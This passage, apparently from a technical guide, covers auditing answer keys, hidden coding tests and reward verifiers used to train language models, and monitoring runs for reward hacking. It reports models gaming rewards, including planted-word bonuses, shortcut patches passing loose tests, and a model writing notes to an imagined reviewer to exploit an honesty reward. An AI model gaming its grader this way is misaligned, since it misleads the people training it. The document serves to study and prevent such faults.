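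Ray also tested existing software. math-verify accepted all ten responses that mentioned the right number in passing without marking it as the final answer. A stricter checker rejected those ten and still accepted all 40 correct responses in the test. Accepting the ten is an error only if the task requires a marked final answer. A JSON validator accepted none of 80 wrong calls, but it had not managed to parse any of them, so the result doesn't show that it can detect wrong calls. For this reason, the log needs to record parsing failures separately.

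Correct test outputs in different forms can be harder to generate than incorrect ones. *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains* (2026) tested verifiers for scientific computing with correct outputs in different forms and with planted errors such as wrong units. The verifiers rejected six of 24 correct geometric outputs because those outputs divided the same surface into a different mesh. Testing with planted errors alone would have missed this fault.

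### When the judge may not know the answer

On expert-level questions, the solvers in step 2 may all fail, and a judge may accept a wrong key because its derivation looks plausible. The data company Scale has tried to improve such audits by having two models solve the problem independently. If the models disagree with each other or with the proposed answer, they debate over several rounds, and a third model gives the verdict.

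Scale tested this on more than 500 problems written by people with doctorates, using open models that were small by current standards. The debate caught 82% of wrong answers, compared with 23% for a single model. But across all of Scale's test sets, the share of correct answers wrongly flagged also rose by an average of 29 percentage points, so part of the improvement came from flagging more answers, both right and wrong.

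Half of the answers in the tests were wrong, far more than in most finished datasets. If 90 of 1,000 answers were wrong, a system that caught 82% of them and mistakenly flagged 29% of the correct ones would flag 338 answers, only 74 of which would be wrong.

Scale reports that adding the debate before the final human review in its production work cut the share of items flagged by that reviewer from 9% to 1%. It doesn't report how many sound items the debate rejected. Scale also used the system to give experts hints that didn't reveal a solution while they wrote their answers. Only 15% of the experts used the hints, but 87% of those changed a wrong answer to a correct one. They chose to use the hints, so that success rate might not hold for everyone.

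Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) relied more on people in *HLE-Verified*, an audit of Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very difficult questions in many subjects. Experts assessed the question, the answer and the reference solution separately, and several models attempted each question eight times. A second group of experts made the decision, using the models' answers as evidence.

They approved 668 of the 2,500 questions as originally published. For questions with repairable flaws, two teams independently proposed corrections and other experts settled the final version. This produced another 1,143 usable questions. Some corrections changed the wording rather than the answer, so 1,143 is not a count of wrong keys. The audit has separate categories for wrong answers, incomplete answers, ambiguous questions and questions that lack necessary information.

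Eight models scored 30 to 40 points higher on the questions with faulty wording or answer keys after these were corrected. This supports the audit, but models also helped to propose and check the corrections, so the corrections may favour answers that models tend to give.

An answer can differ from an approved key and still be defensible. *Theoria* (2026), a system that checks reasoning step by step, certified 105 answers to questions from the 668 that had passed unchanged. Nine did not strictly match the key, so a strict verifier would have given them zero reward. Reviewers considered all nine defensible after allowing for differences in convention, extraction and interpretation.

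Zhai and colleagues could not settle the remaining 689 questions, so they published them separately, noting why each was in doubt and what expertise was needed to resolve it. A training pipeline can also set such questions aside with these notes, and leave them out of the reward until a suitable expert has reviewed them. If it forced a choice between the answer key and the models' answer, later auditors might trust a label that was still in doubt.

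## Auditing the hidden tests of coding tasks

Hidden tests decide the reward in a coding task because there is no short answer for a verifier to compare with a key. A patch must pass all of the tests. A bug usually has many correct fixes, and the tests need to accept all of them while rejecting every wrong patch. Audits published in 2026 found that many test suites fail to do one or the other.

### How a coding task is made and checked

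Most coding tasks come from open-source projects on GitHub. A user describes a problem in an issue, and a programmer submits a pull request, a set of changes that contains a fix and often tests for it. To turn this history into a task, a pipeline restores the code to its state before the fix and gives the agent the issue. It keeps the programmer's fix as the gold patch and hides the tests.

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* describes two groups of hidden tests. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the original code and pass after the fix, so they check whether the patch solves the problem. Pass-to-pass tests pass both before and after the fix, so they check that the patch hasn't broken anything else.

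Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1*, a technical report on a reasoning model, describes a pipeline that reduced 102 million pull requests to 265,617 usable tasks. About 4.87 million of the pull requests changed both code and tests, linked to an issue and met the other entry rules. An agent built a working environment for 2.08 million of these, of which 745,452 had usable fail-to-pass tests. The pipeline then ran each grader several times in the training environment, with an empty patch and with the gold patch. It kept only the tasks whose tests consistently failed with the empty patch and passed with the gold one.

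This check shows that a patch can earn the reward and that doing nothing does not. But it tries only two patches, so it can't show how the tests treat the others that an agent might write. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Arctic-SWE*, describe two tasks that passed the check despite having faulty tests:

- A function in the image library Pillow crashed when asked to invert a black-and-white image. The only fail-to-pass test called the function and ignored the result, so a patch that returned the image unchanged earned full reward. This is a false positive.
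- A program's help text omitted one of its options. The test required the function that prints the help text to return it as a string too, as the gold patch did. A patch that only added the option to the printed text solved the problem but earned nothing. This is a false negative.

### Following one task through the SWE-Gym audit

In November 2026, Zhang and colleagues published an audit of SWE-Gym that looked for such errors one assertion at a time. An assertion is a statement in a test about what must be true, for example that an error message has a certain exact wording. Removing duplicates and unusable tasks left 2,265 of the original 2,438 tasks. Models judged the assertions of 2,001 of these, and the rest failed earlier screening or did not finish the audit.

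One of the tasks comes from Moto, a library that imitates Amazon's cloud services so that programmers can test software without using the real ones. According to the issue, removing a nonexistent permission raises no error in Moto, whereas Amazon's service raises a ResourceNotFoundException. Qwen3.5-9B, the model used in the later training experiment, failed all eight attempts at the task.

The audit works as follows:

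1. Run the tests on an empty patch and on the gold patch, without network access. Remove the task if the gold patch fails or the results vary between runs. Also remove tasks with empty or misleading statements.
2. Have two models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, rate the fail-to-pass assertions against the issue. Each gives the task a score of 0 if no assertion could reject a correct patch, 1 if it is unsure, and 2 or more if it can describe a reasonable patch that an assertion would reject. In the Moto task, the suspicious assertion requires the error message to be "No policy is associated with the given resource."
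3. If both scores are 0, clear the task. Otherwise, each model's coding agent writes a witness, a patch that follows the issue but differs from the gold patch in the suspicious detail, and runs the tests on it. Both Moto witnesses raised the right exception with a different message, and the tests rejected both.
4. If the scores conflict or a model is unsure, each model reviews the other's witness and the two debate once. This happened on 374 tasks, and 171 of them were cleared.
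5. If the tests reject a reasonable witness, decide whether extra information in the task statement would make the assertion fair. If so, add it. If not, remove the task. The Moto repair added one requirement that gives the error message.
6. Check that the addition doesn't reveal the solution, then audit the repaired task from the beginning.

After the repair, Qwen3.5-9B solved the Moto task in seven of eight attempts. It could already write the fix before then, but it could not have inferred the wording that the hidden tests required.

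Only 184 of 588 attempted repairs passed every check. Some tasks never reached the repair stage because their tests called a private function or an internal module, and naming it in the task statement would tell the agent how to write the fix. Even an accepted repair can reveal part of the solution. In a task from the data-versioning tool DVC, the repair had to name the function that the test calls, which also told the agent where to make the change. Across 154 repaired tasks, the average number of successes in eight attempts rose by 2.1. The average did not change on 92 unrepaired tasks that the researchers measured again.

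The audit produced SWE-Gym-Verified, a set of 1,087 tasks that includes the 184 with repaired statements. The models cost at least $1.30 per audited task, not counting the GPT agent's runs.

### How common the false negatives were

Of the 2,001 judged tasks, 1,091 (55%) had tests that rejected a reasonable fix. About half of these verdicts involved tests of behaviour that the issue didn't require. Unspecified interfaces, exact wording and arbitrary design choices each appeared in about a fifth, and some tasks had more than one of these faults.

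The false negatives were concentrated in tasks that the model never solved. Among the original tasks that Zhang and colleagues used for training, the audit found faults that they could not repair in 74% of never-solved tasks and 20% of sometimes-solved ones (one to seven successes in eight attempts). The gap remained among tasks with a single fail-to-pass test, at 62% and 12%, so having more tests, and thus more chances for one to be unfair, does not fully explain the higher rate in never-solved tasks.

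The two models sometimes disagreed about whether a witness was a reasonable fix. For example, one issue reported that a conversion function mishandled arrays with no dimensions, and illustrated the cause with a plain integer. The hidden test also used an integer. One model judged that a patch for arrays alone was enough, while the other judged that it only partly solved the reported problem. After the debate, they still disagreed about 128 of the 1,091 tasks.

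Two of the researchers checked the verdicts by labelling 105 items without seeing the models' decisions. For 33 of the 45 assertions that the audit had flagged, both agreed that neither the issue nor the repository determined what the test required. These 33 consisted of all eight flagged assertions from never-solved tasks and 25 of the 37 from sometimes-solved tasks. Among 30 assertions from tasks that the audit had kept, one researcher found three with this problem and the other found one.

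The 74% figure is better supported than the 20% figure, because up to a third of the flags on sometimes-solved tasks may be false alarms. The contrast still holds if we count only the verdicts that both models upheld, which gives 68% and 13%. It also holds in human labels from *PAIChecker* (2026), a separate study of pull requests that don't match their issues, which give 61% and 21%.

### Whether audited tasks train a better model

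Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B with GRPO on several sets of 512 tasks. The main comparison was between a set of original tasks and a set of audited ones. Each had 77 tasks that the model had never solved and 435 that it had sometimes solved, so the audited set was not simply easier. Another set kept the original tasks but replaced the 77 never-solved ones, as a pass-rate filter would. The last set added tests to the audited tasks to catch wrong patches.

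Each run had 80 steps, with 16 tasks per step and eight rollouts per task. The table gives the average over three seeds on tasks from repositories not in the training data.

| Training set | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 57.2% | 53.8% | |
| Original tasks | 60.2% | 53.5% | 1.4 points |
| Original tasks without never-solved ones | 61.3% | 51.4% | 0.9 points |
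| Audited tasks | 62.6% | 56.2% | 3.9 points |
| Audited tasks with extra tests | 62.6% | 57.3% | 4.5 points |

Training on audited tasks instead of the original ones added 2.4 points on SWE-bench Verified and 2.7 on SWE-bench Pro. The results of individual runs overlapped on each benchmark, but every run on audited tasks had a larger average gain across the two benchmarks than any run on the original tasks. Only 42 of the audited tasks had repaired statements, so the result mainly shows the benefit of replacing flawed tasks.

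The pass-rate filter showed no such gain. Its average was slightly below that of the original tasks, but would have been slightly above it without one poor run. The audited tasks led the filtered set by at least 1.6 points no matter which single run was left out.

The filter didn't help because the flawed tasks it removed contributed almost nothing to training. The original set had 142 flawed tasks, 57 of which the model had never solved. In nearly every group on those 57 tasks, every rollout failed, so the group carried no gradient. The model sometimes solved the other 85, so the filter kept them. Over the three runs, only 21 of the 482 flawed-task groups that carried gradient came from never-solved tasks. Even after filtering, about a fifth of all groups that carried gradient came from flawed tasks.

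In one task from the data-analysis library pandas, the policy has to add a warning for when someone uses an outdated feature. The issue doesn't give the text of the warning, but the hidden test requires the project's exact wording. In one group, all eight rollouts added a warning. The two that passed had reproduced the official sentence, and four others failed only because their wording differed. GRPO therefore reinforced the official wording over equally good alternatives, even though the policy could have produced it only by memorising it or guessing well.

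Never-solved tasks rarely produced a gradient, and when they did, it could reinforce the wrong behavior. In another Moto issue, the requested change was to one function, but the tests required the same change to a second function that the issue didn't mention. Of 40 rollouts during training, 30 made the requested change and earned no reward. The only rollout that earned a reward had also changed the second function.

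The never-solved tasks in the audited set had tests that a correct patch could pass, so the policy began to solve some of them as it improved. These tasks supplied 6.9% of the groups that carried gradient, compared with 2.6% for the never-solved tasks in the original set. The experiment can't separate this benefit from that of removing flawed tasks that were already carrying gradient and giving misleading rewards. It also covers only one model and one collection.

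### Arctic-SWE's three questions

Liu and colleagues had published a larger audit a month earlier, covering tasks from three other collections. Of 21,099 candidates, 17,861 passed the usual check with the original code and the gold patch. An agent based on Qwen3.8-27B then examined each task with the gold patch, the tests and a command line. It answered three questions in a fixed order:

1. Does the gold patch fix the issue?
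2. Do the tests check what the issue asks for?
3. Does the issue state everything that the tests demand?

To answer the second question, the agent wrote its own patches and scored them with the program that gives the reward in training. Some were plausible but wrong, such as a fix that handled only the example in the issue. If one of these passed, the tests were too loose. Others, called witnesses, were correct but worked differently from the gold patch. If one of these failed, the tests were too restrictive.

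The agent asked the third question only if the task had passed the first two. If it then found that the issue left out a requirement, it rewrote the issue to include it. The order matters because when a test accepts only the gold patch's implementation, the issue also looks as if it is missing a requirement. An agent that asked the third question first would add that implementation to the issue, and the task would then be to copy the gold patch.

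| Verdict | Tasks | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Kept with the issue unchanged | 6,267 | 35.1% |
| Kept with the issue rewritten | 1,233 | 6.9% |
| Tests accept a wrong patch | 5,351 | 30.0% |
| Tests reject a correct patch | 3,143 | 17.6% |
| Tests check something else | 885 | 5.0% |
| Gold patch does not fully fix the issue | 926 | 5.2% |
| Failed rewrite or judge error | 56 | 0.3% |

Only 7,500 tasks remained. In about 25% of tasks, the tests were too restrictive or the issue was incomplete, compared with 55% in SWE-Gym. The two figures come from different collections and judges, and the agent gave each task only one verdict, so a test suite with both faults counts only once. The agent also reported the results of its own patches, and nobody independently reran them.

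Liu and colleagues trained one copy of Qwen3.5-4B on the 7,500 kept tasks and another on 7,500 other tasks that had passed the usual check. The model trained on the kept tasks did better on SWE-bench Verified at all five checkpoints they compared. However, the agent had rejected more than 90% of the tasks in the comparison set. An ordinary unfiltered set would contain many more sound tasks, so filtering it would probably produce a smaller gain.

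The final 4-billion-parameter model scored 65.0% on SWE-bench Verified, up from 47.4% before training. Most of that gain didn't require an audit, because the same model had already reached 62.0% after training on 3,606 unaudited tasks with an earlier version of the training method. Its score on the first version of SWE-bench Pro was 38.3% both times.

### Why the studies disagree about false positives

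Liu and colleagues had an agent write stricter tests for the 5,351 tasks with loose tests, rather than discarding those tasks. Every new check had to follow from the issue or from the software's established public behaviour. The gold patch had to pass the new tests, and the original code had to fail them. In one task, a program had to be changed to accept directories as well as single files. A wrong patch could pass the old tests by recognising two common file extensions and ignoring the user's settings. The new tests used a custom extension, so that patch failed.

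The agent produced acceptable tests for 4,909 tasks. Liu and colleagues then trained two models on the same 4,889 tasks, one with the original tests and one with the stricter tests. The model trained with the stricter tests scored 59.1% on SWE-bench Verified after 200 steps, while the other had not exceeded 55.5% by step 350.

Zhang and colleagues found no clear benefit from stricter tests. They collected 1,854 distinct patches that had passed the tests of their audited tasks and had both models look for wrong ones. They counted a patch as a false positive only if both models judged it incorrect and a counterexample confirmed it. The counterexample was a script that gave the same output with the original code and the gold patch but a different one with the suspect patch, which showed that the suspect patch had broken existing behavior.

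By this rule, 26% of the passing patches were false positives and another 37% were undetermined. The researchers turned the counterexamples into 493 new tests covering 143 of the 512 tasks. Training with the new tests lowered the average reward on those tasks by about 13 points. Applying the tests to patches from runs that had never used them lowered it by nearly as much, so the policy had barely learned to avoid the mistakes. Held-out scores changed by −0.1 points on SWE-bench Verified and +1.1 on SWE-bench Pro, both within the variation between seeds.

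The two experiments differ in several ways that could explain the results:

| | SWE-Gym audit | Arctic-SWE |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks with stricter tests | 143 of 512 | Nearly all of 4,889 |
| Tasks chosen because their tests were loose | No | Yes |
| Main target | Patches that break existing behaviour | Partial fixes and shortcuts |
| Model size | 9 billion parameters | 4 billion parameters |
| Runs per training set | 3 | 1 |

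Coverage is probably the most important difference. In a sample of passing patches from training, Zhang and colleagues' new tests caught only 25% of the false positives, so most wrong patches still earned full reward. Their experiment shows that a partial repair may make no measurable difference, but it is weak evidence about a thorough one. Liu and colleagues tested a much broader repair on tasks where it had the most room to help, but they did only one run per set, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

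The type of error may matter too. In the arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues, false positives did the most damage when the policy learned to produce them more often. In the SWE-Gym runs, it did not learn to do so, and the new tests rejected about 19% of passing patches on the affected tasks throughout training. A shortcut that works across many tasks would be easier to learn than many unrelated errors, but neither study measured which shortcuts the policy learned.

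Both studies also scored their models on benchmarks whose tests accept some wrong patches, so a policy that wrote fewer wrong patches might not score much higher. A better experiment would cover every task, use several seeds and check the final patches with stricter tests than the benchmark's.

### Checking the tests that models write

The share of tasks found to accept wrong patches depends on how thorough the search is. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) had models search for such patches on 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Claude Sonnet 4 found a patch that passed the tests but behaved differently from the gold patch on 22.4% of the tasks. The stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so on 57.8%, averaged over three runs. A patch that behaves differently may still be valid, so Rajan also counted only differences on cases that the issue describes, which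 lowered the rates to 8.2% and 21.8%.

The audit did not count every passing patch as an exploit, because the search sometimes found the real fix and including those fixes would have overstated the problem. When Sonnet 5.5 had no access to the gold patch, 31% of its passing patches matched the gold patch except for trivial differences such as formatting.

Rajan also examined patches from the training data of an open coding agent. Of 873 that had passed their tests, 19.4% behaved differently from the reference fix on a case in the issue, and a model reviewer judged 6.9% to be wrong. The latter rate was 5.4% in a sample from R2E-Gym. Both rates are well below the 26% in the SWE-Gym audit, partly because that audit also counted damage to behaviour not covered in the issue. Fixing false negatives doesn't remove these errors. After the repairs in SWE-Bench Pro V2, the tests for 23 of 100 sampled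 tasks still accepted a wrong patch.

A model can write a new test to reject a wrong patch that the hidden tests accept, but the new test may itself be faulty. Rajan tried this with Claude Sonnet 4 and ran each new test on the gold patch. Of the 105 tests that gave a clear result, 65 (62%) rejected the gold patch. Six of the faulty tests that Rajan examined had ordinary bugs, such as a wrong import path or an assertion that contradicted the documentation. Adding such a test to the verifier makes the task impossible, because even the gold patch gets no reward.

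A judge that only read the tests did not notice that some of them also failed on the gold patch. In a run without the gold-patch check, it decided 24 times that a test would block a wrong patch. In 14 of those cases, the test failed on the gold patch too. The judge reported that seven of eight tasks had been repaired, but running the tests confirmed only one repair.

Checking the gold patch removed that error but left another. In the three runs that included the check, execution could settle 42 of the judge's approvals, and 16 were wrong because the test accepted both the gold patch and the wrong one. A new test therefore has to run on at least four kinds of code:

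| Code under test | Required result |
|---|---|
| Original code | Fail for a fail-to-pass test, pass for a pass-to-pass test |
| Gold patch | Pass |
| The wrong patch that prompted the test | Fail |
| Other patches believed to be correct | Pass |

The rule in the last row guards against a test that accepts the gold patch only because the test copies that patch's wording or design. Zhang and colleagues applied this rule and lost many useful tests. In one task from the pydantic library, five of the seven passing patches were false positives. They discarded four of the five tests written to catch them, because those four rejected another patch that might have been correct. The remaining test caught one false positive.

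A crashed or skipped check should count as a failure. Rajan found that one of the audit's scripts had been applying only the parts of each patch that fitted, without reporting an error, and then running the tests. With the checks in place, the improved pipeline produced working tests for 290 of 324 wrong patches in the agent's training data. The first attempt's high failure rate therefore shows that every new test should be run, but it doesn't justify avoiding model-written tests.

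### Judging a task as a whole

Many pipelines use a cheaper audit in which a judge labels the whole task without testing particular assertions. *SPICE* (Bhatia, Oliva and colleagues, 2025) labels tasks for issue clarity, test coverage and the effort needed. According to *SWE-rebench V2* (2026), SPICE takes a consensus of several model passes, and its labels agree with human ones. SWE-rebench V2 adds similar labels during task collection and calibrates its filter on human-checked tasks.

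Such labels depend heavily on what the judge is asked to look for. SPICE and *PAIChecker* assessed 644 of the same tasks. SPICE flagged 143 and PAIChecker flagged 281, with only 78 in common. About 62 would overlap by chance, and Cohen's kappa is only 0.10. SPICE applies the criteria of SWE-bench Verified, while PAIChecker looks for a mismatch between the pull request and the issue, so both sets of flags could be correct about different faults.

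*The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes a judge that can explore the repository and run commands. The judge decides whether the instructions are clear and whether the tests match them. Deciding whether the tests match was harder. In the best configurations, the judge's F1 against human labels was 81% on that decision and 95% on clarity.

Showing this judge the gold patch raised its recall on the second question from 79% to 87%, while precision fell from 79% to 76%. The gold patch can help a judge understand what a test checks, even though seeing the reference tends to bias judges that audit answer keys. The SWE-Gym audit addressed this bias by telling its models that the gold patch was only one possible solution.

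The Qwen researchers also found that never-solved tasks were more often of low quality. When they filtered the training data with their judge, the model improved on SWE-bench Pro and a multilingual version of SWE-bench, and did about as well as before on SWE-bench Verified. Unlike the SWE-Gym experiment, this one did not match the filtered and unfiltered tasks for difficulty, so it can't isolate the effect of removing bad tests.

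Microsoft AI uses an agent to inspect the statement, the repository and the tests together. It scores each task for clarity, test quality, feasibility and the risk of leaking the solution. Some statements were as vague as "fix things", and the real requirements appeared only in the hidden tests. For low-quality tasks, the agent rewrites the statement to match the tests more closely. The other audits suggest first checking whether the tests require legitimate behaviour, since rewriting the statement can make an unfair test look fair.

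A label for the whole task is enough to justify dropping it, but repairing the task requires knowing which assertion is at fault and what information is missing. A compromise is to have a model rate each assertion without running witnesses. In the SWE-Gym audit, Claude's ratings alone matched the final verdict on 91% of tasks and GPT's on 95%. Some of this agreement was guaranteed, because the audit used the ratings to decide which tasks to clear without running a witness. Nobody has yet trained a model on tasks selected this way.

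### Flaws that experts had missed

Expert review doesn't guarantee fair tests either. OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by having three experts review each of 1,699 problems and keeping 500. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of those 500, chosen because the model o3 had not solved them consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each one.

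OpenAI's audit found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138 problems. The tests demanded a particular implementation in 35.5% of the 138, and checked behaviour missing from the description in 18.8%. The remaining flawed problems had other faults. In one problem, the tests imported a function called get_annotation, which the description never mentioned. A correct patch without a function of that name would fail before any test could run. Because OpenAI chose problems that a model often failed, 59.4% is not an estimate for the whole benchmark. But the flawed problems in this group alone make up about 16% of the benchmark's 500 problems.

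OpenAI then recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation in July after a second audit. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an automated filter that read the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. Agents investigated each flagged task several times, and a researcher made the final decision. Separately, five engineers reviewed each one.

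The agents and the researcher found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the benchmark), while the engineers found 249 (34.1%). OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30%. The two reviews differed most on tests that checked too little. The engineers chose this as the most common problem in 9.4% of all tasks, compared with 4.1% for the agents. Both reviews covered only the flagged tasks, so they could not find flaws that the filter had missed.

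The first audit also showed why a successful attempt doesn't prove that a task's tests are fair. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't ask for, and the model's reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from the software's release notes. A model that has seen the original fix can pass an unfair test that a better programmer would fail. It is therefore safer to audit some of a training set's solved tasks as well as the unsolved ones, especially those whose tests depend on exact names or wording.

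## Watching for a faulty verifier while training runs

An audit before training covers only the responses that someone thought to test or that the untrained policy wrote. As the policy changes during training, it may start to exploit a fault the audit missed. It may also improve enough to write correct solutions that the tests reject, a fault that stayed hidden while the policy's solutions were wrong anyway.

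Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) measured how quickly training can make a rare behaviour common. The company had Llama-3.2-1B write stories about an ancient forest and rewarded one word that the prompt didn't mention. "Tuesday" appeared in 0.16% of the untrained model's stories and in 47.7% after 100 steps. "Midnight" started at 1.56% and passed 50% after 18 steps.

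In a second experiment, most of the model's reward came from following formatting instructions, and writing "silver" earned a hidden bonus. When the model had to pass every formatting check at once, which it almost never did, "silver" appeared in half of its responses after 38 steps. When it could improve gradually on seven checks, this took 77 steps. A policy may therefore start exploiting a fault only when it stops making progress on the task. The model was very small and the bonus was planted, so the step counts won't carry over to other runs.

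### Comparing the verifier with a judge

A judge that reads a sample of rollouts can reveal when the verifier starts to go wrong:

1. Every 20 steps or so, draw random samples of accepted and rejected rollouts, with extra ones from rare types of task.
2. Save the full response or record of actions, the extracted answer or final code, the verifier's log, the reward and the checkpoint.
3. Give the judge the task and the rollout without the reward, and ask whether the work is correct, wrong or uncertain.
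4. For each type of task, record the share of accepted rollouts that the judge considers wrong and the share of rejected rollouts that it considers correct.
5. Look for anything the disagreements have in common, such as a task, a phrase or an error message.
6. If either share changes suddenly, rerun the judge on saved rollouts from an early checkpoint. If its verdicts on those have changed too, the judge is the cause.
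7. Confirm a suspected fault by running code or asking a person before changing any reward.

The judge raises some false alarms, so a steady disagreement rate of 10% may not indicate a faulty verifier. A change in the rate is more informative. With 200 accepted rollouts per check, a rate of 10% has a standard error of about 2 points, so a rise to 20% would stand out, but a rise to 13% could be chance.

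*AMARIS* (2026), a system for improving rubrics during training, has a judge analyse individual rollouts and give a confidence level for any suspected reward hacking. A reviewer can use these levels to decide which cases to read first. The judge's prompt also includes the policy's size and training step, which could bias the judge towards finding progress. It is safer to leave out both details when asking the judge whether a response is correct.

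A stricter verifier can sometimes replace the judge. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) trained four models on programming problems with a leaky evaluator and used a strict one only for auditing. The gap between the two evaluators' pass rates measures how much of the reward comes from the leak. If the strict evaluator is fast enough to run on every rollout, it should supply the reward, but a slow one can still grade a sample of rollouts.

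EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* sets out a plan to test "canaries", easily exploited problems placed among the other training problems. If the policy starts exploiting them, it may be exploiting unknown faults too. Canaries should not contribute to the reward, or they will teach the behaviour they are meant to detect.

### When reward rises and correctness does not

The invented figures below come from a run on science questions, with 200 accepted and 200 rejected rollouts sampled at each check.

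| Step | Accepted by the verifier | Accepted but judged wrong | Rejected but judged correct | Judged correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 10% | 4% | 30% |
| 100 | 42% | 12% | 4% | 39% |
| 200 | 55% | 28% | 4% | 41% |
| 300 | 70% | 43% | 4% | 41% |

The last column is the average of the two samples, weighted by their shares of all rollouts. At step 300, it is 0.70 × 57% + 0.30 × 4%, or 41%. Between steps 100 and 300, the pass rate rose by 28 points, while judged correctness rose by only about 2 points.

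The next step is to find out which types of question the disagreements come from. At step 300, the judge rejected 86 of the 200 rollouts that the verifier had accepted. If 70 of these are among the 72 rollouts on unit conversion, the disagreement rate for the other 128 is 12.5%, about the same as for the whole sample at step 100. A person who reads ten of the 70 might find that the verifier compares the numbers and ignores the units.

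Reward can also rise without judged correctness for reasons that have nothing to do with false positives:

| Possible reason | Check |
|---|---|
| The policy has learned a format that the verifier can read | See whether fewer rejected rollouts are judged correct |
| The reward includes points for format or length | Plot each part of the reward separately |
| Training has moved on to different tasks | Repeat the comparison on a fixed set of tasks |
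| The judge can't follow the policy's newer solutions | Have a program or a person check a sample |
| Responses have outgrown the judge's input limit | Count the responses that were cut off |
| The provider has updated the judge | Rerun it on saved rollouts |

The fourth column of the example makes the format explanation unlikely, because the share of rejected rollouts judged correct stayed at 4%.

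### Finding when the problem began

Judges can also search a training run's log for the step at which reward hacking began. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes a controlled test for this called CHERRL. One judge scored each response against a rubric, and another added a bonus of 0.5 if the response had a planted feature, such as self-praise or certain words. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on the sum of the two and kept the rubric score as a clean reward for comparison. The policy learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight settings.

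They dated the onset of hacking by when the average gap between total and clean reward reached a threshold and the planted feature appeared in a large enough share of high-scoring responses. They tried 12 combinations of thresholds, ranging from 0.08 to 0.12 for the gap and from 15% to 30% for the share, and took the most common date. The onsets ranged from step 68 to step 478. In one run, the 12 combinations gave dates from step 301 to step 443, so hacking doesn't always start at a single moment.

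The more often a feature accompanied good responses early in training, the sooner it generally spread. In the run with an onset at step 68, the feature was about equally common in good and bad responses. In the two runs with onsets after step 450, the odds of finding it in a good response were little more than half those for a bad one.

Wang and colleagues then gave several detectors the prompts, responses, rubrics and total scores, but not the clean reward. Their own agent compared early responses with late ones, guessed what had changed, used a program to count how often the change appeared, and narrowed down when it happened. The fixed monitors read three responses, with their reasoning, at each of 16 evenly spaced training steps, and could not compare steps.

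| Detector | Runs missed | Total error in dating the onset |
|---|---|---|
| Search agent with Qwen3.5-plus | 0 of 6 | 120 steps |
| Claude Code with Qwen3.5-plus | 0 of 6 | 198 steps |
| Claude Code with Claude Sonnet | 0 of 6 | 269 steps |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus | 0 of 6 | 274 steps |
| Fixed monitor without scores | 3 of 6 | 217 steps over three runs |
| Fixed monitor with scores | 3 of 6 | 300 steps over three runs |

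A sudden increase in self-congratulatory responses is easier to spot than a single one, which may look harmless. This supports comparing checkpoints as well as checking individual rollouts. But the fixed monitors read just 48 responses per run, while the search agent had no limit on its tool calls, so the agent's advantage may come partly from reading more. All the runs contained hacking, so the experiment gives no false-alarm rate. The detectors also worked on finished logs, so the results don't show how soon they would have raised the alarm during training.

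### Deciding whether the model or the task failed

The judge in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* looked for the opposite fault, tests that reject correct work. The researchers ran Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, each with two agent programs, on all 731 coding tasks. The judge read every failed run and flagged a task if the tests had rejected a patch that fitted a reasonable reading of the instructions. For each flag, the researchers recorded the type of defect, where to fix it, a proposed edit and which agents had passed or failed.

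In one task, the instructions told the agent to fall back on the name of an application's folder. Two agents reported "Sample.app", but the test expected "Sample". No agent solved the task until the instructions mentioned removing the ".app" ending. All five systems tested after that change solved it.

The table counts the main defect in each task repaired or removed during the whole revision, including defects found by other audits and a final review.

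| Defect | Repaired | Removed |
|---|---|---|
| The verifier or environment decides the result regardless of the solution | 228 | 19 |
| The tests require something the instructions don't mention | 119 | 22 |
| The tests leave part of the change unchecked | 1 | 33 |
| The instructions give away the solution or the tests | 18 | 4 |
| The instructions contradict the tests | 10 | 5 |
| Other | 15 | 6 |

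Models proposed flags on 200 tasks across the failure audit and the audit of the task files, and 23 engineers spent 404 hours reviewing those tasks. The engineers rejected the flags on 45 tasks, most often because the task had been flagged for instructions that gave away the solution when they did not. They did not change any tests to match the instructions. After an engineer edited the instructions, another engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the reference patch had to write a solution that passed the hidden tests.

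A training pipeline can copy the way this audit attributes failures, with some changes. Reading only failed runs can't reveal false positives, so the judge must also read accepted rollouts. The benchmark's agents were very strong, whereas a weaker policy's own mistakes will cause most of its failures, so it makes sense to run a stronger agent on tasks the policy keeps failing and have the judge read those attempts too. Human review is harder to copy. The engineers spent about two hours per flagged task. If the same share of tasks were flagged and each took as long to review, a training set of 20,000 tasks would need about 11,000 hours. Removing most flagged tasks instead of reviewing them would take less time.

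Training can use the benchmark's new grading method directly. The old verifier ran in the sandbox the agent had used. In 44 runs, it could not install the hidden tests because the agent had edited a file that the tests also changed. The new verifier restores such files and does the final grading in a fresh copy of the environment with the agent's patch applied. This also discards any changes the agent made outside the patch to influence its grade.

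### Repairing, retiring, dropping or penalising

Repairing the verifier removes the cause of the wrong rewards. Retiring the task is quicker, and is usually better when the task is easy to replace or nobody can agree on the correct behaviour. Neither fix undoes what the policy has already learned. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview began writing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that mentioned no reviewer, and adding caveats to exploit a reward for honesty. In February, Anthropic rolled back three days of training, changed the environments and resumed from the earlier checkpoint.

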